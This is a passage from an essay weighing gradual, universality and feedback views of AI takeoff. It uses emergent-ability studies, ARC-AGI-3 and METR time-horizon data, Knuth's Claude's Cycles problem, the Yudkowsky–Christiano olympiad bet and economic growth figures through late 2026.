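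Strict scoring rules are sometimes the right ones. A bookkeeper's total is wrong if one digit is wrong, so a client who pays only for correct accounts will see a sudden jump where Schaeffer and colleagues see gradual improvement. The jump is real for the client, but it reflects how useful the answers are rather than what is happening inside the model. Anyone tracking the accuracy of individual digits could have predicted it.

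### Thresholds that survive better scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, thought researchers should compare models by loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, so a small model with enough training could match a larger one with less training.

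On eight of their twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than chance until loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions with measures that give partial credit, including the Brier score, so the metric alone does not explain it.

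But the curve they found bends at 2.2 rather than jumping, and scores climb gradually from there. A model just beyond the threshold is barely better than one just short of it, as the gradual view would predict for a machine that has only just become able to do something.

The other important finding is about luck. Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model of each size, because large models cost too much to train repeatedly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random starting values. In one task, the models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

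At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that failed. Larger models mainly landed in the successful group more often, rather than all doing the task slightly better. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The most common result switches from failure to success, and a researcher who trains one model of each size may well see a dramatic jump, even though the chance of success has risen by only 20 percentage points.

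Zhao and colleagues found evidence for each side of the dispute. The two groups remained when the runs were scored with partial credit, so each model really had either learned the method or failed to. There was also a true minimum size, below which no run succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the visible jump did not show where the minimum was.

They repeated the experiment on a real language model with 500 million parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They gave its last layer new random values 80 times, each time training it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly every run scored close to zero. With 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored about 25% or more. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. In the successful runs, the model had mainly learned to answer in the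 required multiple-choice format, which is not much of a step towards general intelligence.

### Whether anyone can see it coming

Researchers have developed methods to forecast sudden gains in ability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) does this using models that still fail at a task. A little extra training on the task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the size of this shift helps predict when it will appear without the extra training. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes another method. It predicts a model's loss from the computation used to train it, then predicts the model's test scores from the loss. The errors were about 5% for models with 7 billion parameters and about 10% for models with 13 billion.

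*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring a forecaster to say in advance when an ability will appear in a particular training run and how uncertain that estimate is. To count false alarms, the test includes runs in which the ability can never appear, for example because the necessary data are missing.

All these methods require someone to choose the ability beforehand. Wei and colleagues noted that nobody knows every task a language model can do, because its developers did not explicitly train it on most of them. An ability that no one has thought to test could still come as a surprise, even if its arrival was predictable.

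### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

The sharpest recent rise in scores was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so slow trial and error earns little. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%. According to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

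The setup is the software that passes each game to the model and determines what the model can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two problems with the setup used for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of play got too long, the software also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%.

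Judging by the official scores in July, AI could hardly play these games. But with its memory intact, the same model already scored about four-fifths as high as the average tester. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach to make comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, since comparing companies and estimating what a model can do require different tests.

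| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (official score) | 7.8% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Setup cannot explain the whole increase, because scores also rose steeply within each column. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a "step-function change". On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's official score from July. With its memory preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, and at the highest effort it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of game levels.

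Even the gain on the standard setup may come partly from better memory. That setup discards a model's reasoning and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, so a model that keeps better notes loses less. GPT-6 Astra wrote unusually dense and precise notes, in a shorthand it made up for each game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* also suggests that memory affects scores. Strands, which makes software for running AI agents, got that score from Anthropic's Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% officially. So much of the ability was there before the official scores showed it.

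The scores do not show whether GPT-6 Astra improved through more computation, different training or a new method, since any of these would have the same effect on the table. The improvement between models was real and rapid, but the change of setup made it look larger and later than it was.

ARC Prize found an abrupt change within individual games. Once one of the best models understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize calls this a "more binary-like pattern"; it had expected even a successful AI to need many more actions than a person. The pattern resembles the 16 binary digits, where two-thirds of the answer was no use. But understanding one game doesn't give a model an understanding of the next, and its overall score rises with the number of games it has worked out.

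ARC Prize does not think solving the test proves general intelligence. Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### One threshold or many

The universality view requires abilities to arrive together as well as suddenly, because a machine that became general in one step should become able to learn all sorts of unrelated things at about the same time. But the abilities in Wei and colleagues' table appeared at amounts of training computation that differed by a factor of up to about 28,000. When Baherwani and colleagues trained small models on binary digits, different runs learned even the parts of a single task in different orders.

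Four tests began to improve at the same loss, 2.2, which is the nearest thing to a common threshold. Two were exams and two were the same mathematical problems in different languages, so they are less varied than four tests might be. The other eight tests had been improving all along. Du and colleagues suspect that the four were simply harder.

A model can also learn single skills suddenly while its overall performance improves smoothly. If it acquires 10,000 small skills, each in an instant but at different times, its average performance rises in steps of a hundredth of a percentage point, too small to see on a graph. We therefore cannot infer from a smooth curve that the underlying learning is gradual, or from a jump on one test that the whole model has changed.

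Some researchers would say that even many such jumps are beside the point. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) reports a distinction that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell drew in 2025 between emergent capabilities and emergent intelligence. It summarises the first as doing "more with more", as when a larger model gains another skill, and the second as doing "more with less", by finding simple ideas that solve many different problems. On this account, a defender of the universality view should look for a sudden fall in how much a model needs to learn something new. GPT-6 Astra's ability to solve puzzle games in few actions is a small piece of evidence of that kind, though only for those games.

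Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the human threshold may have depended on many factors, each of which had to be good enough before they worked together. A machine whose separate skills improved gradually could then cross the threshold suddenly, like the program that steadily mastered a bookkeeper's tasks but couldn't replace the bookkeeper until the tenth year. But that threshold depended on the skills bookkeeping required, and the date would be different for a job that required different skills.

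## The years since 2023 as a test of the three views

More than three and a half years have passed since Knuth questioned ChatGPT. Anyone who held the gradual view in 2023 should have expected widely used machines that improve by steps and begin to change the economy well before superintelligence. On the universality view, language models should have become better imitators without creating important new knowledge. The feedback view predicts steady progress until machines do enough of the AI research, and faster progress after that. These expectations overlap, so much of what has happened fits more than one view.

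### Claude's Cycles

Knuth's second encounter with AI came less than three years after the first. *Claude's Cycles*, dated 28 February 2026, describes a problem he had worked on for several weeks while writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*.

The problem starts with a cube of m × m × m points, each labelled by three coordinates i, j and k that run from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave every point, one for each coordinate, and each arrow adds 1 to its coordinate, with m − 1 wrapping round to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. When m is 3, there are 81 arrows to divide into three trips of 27. Knuth had solved this case, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but Knuth wanted a general rule.

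Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that was three weeks old, and told it to write up each experiment before starting the next. Simple formulas failed and exhaustive search was too slow. Random search found solutions for particular sizes but no pattern, and after the 25th experiment Claude wrote in its notes, "Need pure math". In the 30th experiment, Claude went back to a solution from the 20th and noticed a regularity in it. The 31st, about an hour after the start, produced a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers then checked it for every odd m up to 101.

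The regularity involves s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. For the first of the three trips, the rule is:

- If s is 0, increase i when j is m − 1, and otherwise increase k.
- If s is between 0 and m − 1, increase k when i is m − 1, and otherwise increase j.
- If s is m − 1, increase k when i is 0, and otherwise increase j.

With m = 3, a trip that starts at 022 goes on to 002, 000, 001, 011 and so on, through all 27 points.

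Knuth proved that this works for every odd m. The first coordinate, i, changes only when s is 0 and j is m − 1, so he could treat each value of i separately. While i is 0, k goes up by 2 from one point with s = 0 to the next. Steps of 2 around a circle of m places reach every place when m is odd, whereas they would miss half if m were even. He also proved that exactly 760 solutions of the same general form, including the one Claude found, work for all odd m.

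Stappers had to restart the session after errors and keep reminding Claude to document its work. When he asked it to go on to even values of m, it got stuck, and by the end it could no longer write and run its test programs properly. Yet within about a week other people had used OpenAI's models to settle the even case too. One model produced a 14-page proof that Knuth called apparently flawless, and the man who had prompted it said he had not needed to edit the proof.

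Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". He did not give a new percentage, and a suitable one is hard to choose for a system that solved a problem he was stuck on but could not run a program later that day.

### A billion users

Knuth had imagined millions of people using partly intelligent machines. By late 2026 more than a billion people were using them, and the machines were as uneven as the one Stappers used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working alone, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Even the skill that most impressed Knuth in 2023 is in dispute. He thought ChatGPT's prose was better than nearly all human copy, but Mowshowitz's newsletter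 *AI #196* (November 2026) calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

So there is a period in which machines well short of human level in many kinds of work are widely used. This supports Knuth, but only weakly, since Vinge and Yudkowsky expected weaker machines too. Deutsch can also accept the facts and deny that the machines are partly intelligent. How fast the machines improve and how much they matter are better tests.

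### How METR measures the pace

The most widely quoted evidence on pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. To find an AI's horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the horizon, the curve is

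chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 8 hours and a b of 1, the chance is 80% on a two-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-3.5, the model used in the original ChatGPT. The latest figure comes from METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

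| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| Best model in March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Best public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. An increase from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months is only 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The choice of tasks matters a good deal. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it revised its task collection in January 2026 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

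None of this looks like the jumps AI Impacts searched for, which had to be at least ten years ahead of the previous trend. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon 2.4 times as long. At one doubling every 131 days, that increase would take about five and a half months, so the new model was about three months ahead of the trend.

Even people who follow these numbers closely have found them hard to predict. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6's result of 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The collection contained few tasks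 that Opus 4.6 could not do, so the plausible range ran from about 5 hours to 66. November's 27 hours is close to her January forecast, though it was measured on harder tasks.

Whether AI progress looks exponential may also depend on how ability is measured. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Nobody knows whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as big an improvement as going from 16 hours to 32. A straight line on METR's graph therefore shows regular progress in the length of tasks, but an equally reasonable measure of ability might curve.

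### Test tasks and office work

METR's tasks differ from most paid work in ways that probably make the machines look more capable than they are. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledged for the original collection. A computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few have severe consequences for a mistake or require careful use of a scarce resource. Witkin also objects that the sample of people METR timed was very small and biased. The new collection has more open-ended tasks, and models do worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

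AI companies have begun to publish how well the machines do on their own researchers' work, and the figures are much lower than METR's estimates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the machines' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the task might be up to ten times as fast.

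Naam also argues that progress at OpenAI is far slower than METR's graph suggests, but OpenAI's own summary gives a different impression. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Both can be right. If the typical tasks in these groups take three hours and six hours, fitting METR's curve to the four percentages shows the task length that agents complete half the time rising from 54 minutes to about 2 hours 20 minutes, a doubling every five months. But the length they complete 80% of the time rises only from 13 minutes to 17, because b falls from 1 to about 0.66. The fit is crude, with only two points for each month, and researchers may have given better agents vaguer instructions. Still, it suggests that the agents became much more likely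 to finish long jobs without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Employers gain a lot from that if they can check the results, but very little otherwise.

This unevenness also affects claims of faster progress. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models on enormous numbers of checked answers.

### The economy so far

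Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a milder version from him, an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. An eight-year doubling requires about 9% a year.

World output has kept growing by roughly 3% a year. US output grew by 2% to 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, and output per hour worked grew at broadly similar rates. If AI raised productivity growth to 5% a year, economists would call it a historic boom, but the economy would still take 14 years to double.

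Christiano's criterion has therefore not been met, but it has not failed either, because world output has not doubled in one year. The criterion gets harder to satisfy the sooner superintelligence comes. Suppose output first doubles in a single year in 2029. Growth has been about 3% in each of the first two of the preceding four years, 2025 and 2026, so output would have to grow by 37% in 2027 and again in 2028 to meet the criterion. If the one-year doubling came in 2040 instead, weaker machines would have more than a decade to transform the economy first.

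In 2022 Christiano suggested an easier bet to Yudkowsky. He gave a 25% chance that the world would see four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, clearly caused by automation. He admitted the terms were unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on the economy. Over the 20 months when the longest time horizon METR measured rose from 1 hour to 27, the world economy grew by about 5%. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation of ordinary growth until very late in AI's development. But it also fits the view that AI will never do much for growth, and Christiano did not predict a boom by any particular year.

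The effects are large in at least one industry, AI itself. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. This fits Christiano's expectation that AI becomes useful in one field after another. But if AI research is one of the first of those fields, the feedback view also gains support, because the machines may speed up their own development before people in most other industries notice them.

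### Imitation and the proofs of autumn 2026

Deutsch wrote in 2011 that chatbots could become much better at imitating people without getting any closer to thinking. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced results that are hard to describe as imitation.

In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The first computer-checkable version ran to 17.4 million lines. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000, and that further proofs kept arriving quickly, some from Google. No expert had written a proof of the hypothesis for Claude to copy, so imitation cannot fully explain the result.

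Defenders of the universality view have two good replies, the first of which Deutsch made before these results appeared. The Decoder quotes him as saying that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, rather than mechanically turning them into actions as a model turns prompts into output. He thinks science means seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, and criticising and testing the guesses. People had recognised the Riemann hypothesis as important long before any machine worked on it.

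Claude's log of 31 experiments contains most of what Deutsch describes. Claude guessed, tested, gave reasons for abandoning an approach and went back to an earlier result with a better idea. The problem came from Knuth, but a student who solves a problem from a teacher is also thinking. Deutsch could answer that the student chose to become a mathematician and Claude did not. That is true, but the difference is then one of motive, and a machine that works only on problems people give it might still change the world a great deal.

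The other reply is about learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI companies pay experts to write training exercises for one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People do not have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that these exercises would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, so the companies' spending suggests that such models are not near. He partly accepts the objection that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately.

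The autumn's proofs weaken Patel's argument less than Deutsch's. Proofs are the easiest kind of work to check, and a model can train on millions of attempts that a computer marks. Nothing similar exists for learning an unfamiliar job in a week. The tests that models designed for METR are also evidence for Patel's argument, since none was useful and designing a test requires a sense of which questions matter. But counting only useful tests is a strict measure, and such measures can hide improvement until quite late.

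Neither reply supports the idea of a single step. In 2023 ChatGPT could not count the chapters of a novel. In 2024 a specialised system solved four of six olympiad problems, and in February 2026 a general one found a construction that Knuth had been looking for. By November Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody could draw the line of general intelligence between any two of these systems, but the machines on either side would look similar.

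### Two forecasts about the olympiad

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that would be settled before any AI catastrophe. They found one clear case, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%" for the gold.

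They agreed to score the result in bits. The winner's credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of his probability for what happened to the loser's. Yudkowsky would get log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, for a gold medal. Christiano would get log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, for no gold. An observer who had trusted them equally would respond to a 1-bit win by giving Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano.

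On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It did not solve the sixth problem, which Christiano's rule counted as the hardest that year. Readers argued over whether the announcement met every condition of the bet, but the ability plainly existed before the bet's deadline.

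Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though at 16% he also thought the event would probably not happen. Christiano wrote beforehand that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable not to change one's views very much. One reader proposed raising the weight given to Yudkowsky's views by about 5% instead of doubling it. Another said that most people who worked in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. If so, the forecast shows only that Yudkowsky was less wrong than Christiano.

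The medal is an even weaker test of whether progress is sudden or gradual, because an AI can reach a milestone early while improving smoothly. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written shortly before the contest, notes that Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. But the best general-purpose models could solve only two of six on a similar American contest in 2025, so their improvement by July was abrupt, though it still took months. Christiano had expected AI to take a long time and to arrive smoothly. The medal is evidence against the first belief, and he had said in advance that it would make him expect powerful AI sooner.

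### One record, several readings

By November 2026 Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, sounded as worried as anyone. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. This is consistent with his old view that a slow takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards, and the weaker machines he predicted did arrive first. But he also predicted that the world would be visibly transformed before the dangerous stage, and so far it has not been.

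People who hold the feedback view give most weight to METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which estimated the company's recent progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Mowshowitz notes that the analyst Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the year's research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now says the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 after all.

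Anthropic's staff told METR that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If they are right, and progress is only 1.9 times as fast, then nearly half of the research process is not getting faster. That would limit progress to about twice its old pace unless AI starts to speed up that part too. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. More spending on experiments and staff could speed up progress even if training runs grew no faster than before, so this explanation is compatible with METR's finding about training computation.

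Defenders of the universality view can argue that the same years produced only a very good tool. Byrnes said that the world just before the real breakthrough would look much like the present one, with better language models that people take for granted. The flat growth figures fit that prediction, but the proofs are harder to reconcile with his view that these models lacked the core of intelligence, because the models have now done things that hardly anyone alive could do.

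Cotra suggests in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that many people who seem to agree about AI's timing disagree about what follows. She proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, would happen at the old human rate in the time that AI takes one calendar year, once it can do all the scientists' thinking. In the fast version, software improves beyond recognition within months while the physical world looks normal, and then centuries' worth of technological progress happens in weeks or days. In the slow version, AI also has to automate the factories and laboratories, and the change takes years. She suspects that most people who worry little about AI expect science to speed up modestly, with no takeoff at all.

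Another view is that takeoff has already begun, under conditions that nobody modelled. Early writers usually defined takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. They did not plan for systems that do many ordinary jobs worse than a person yet prove the Riemann hypothesis and help build their successors. Yudkowsky similarly said of OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

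The reply is that Christiano's argument was about how much the world would have changed by the time the most powerful systems appeared, and never depended on human-level AI arriving as a single event. If takeoff began in 2026, it began in an economy growing at 3%. By his criterion, it will count as slow only if growth rises to several times that rate and stays there for years before superintelligence arrives.
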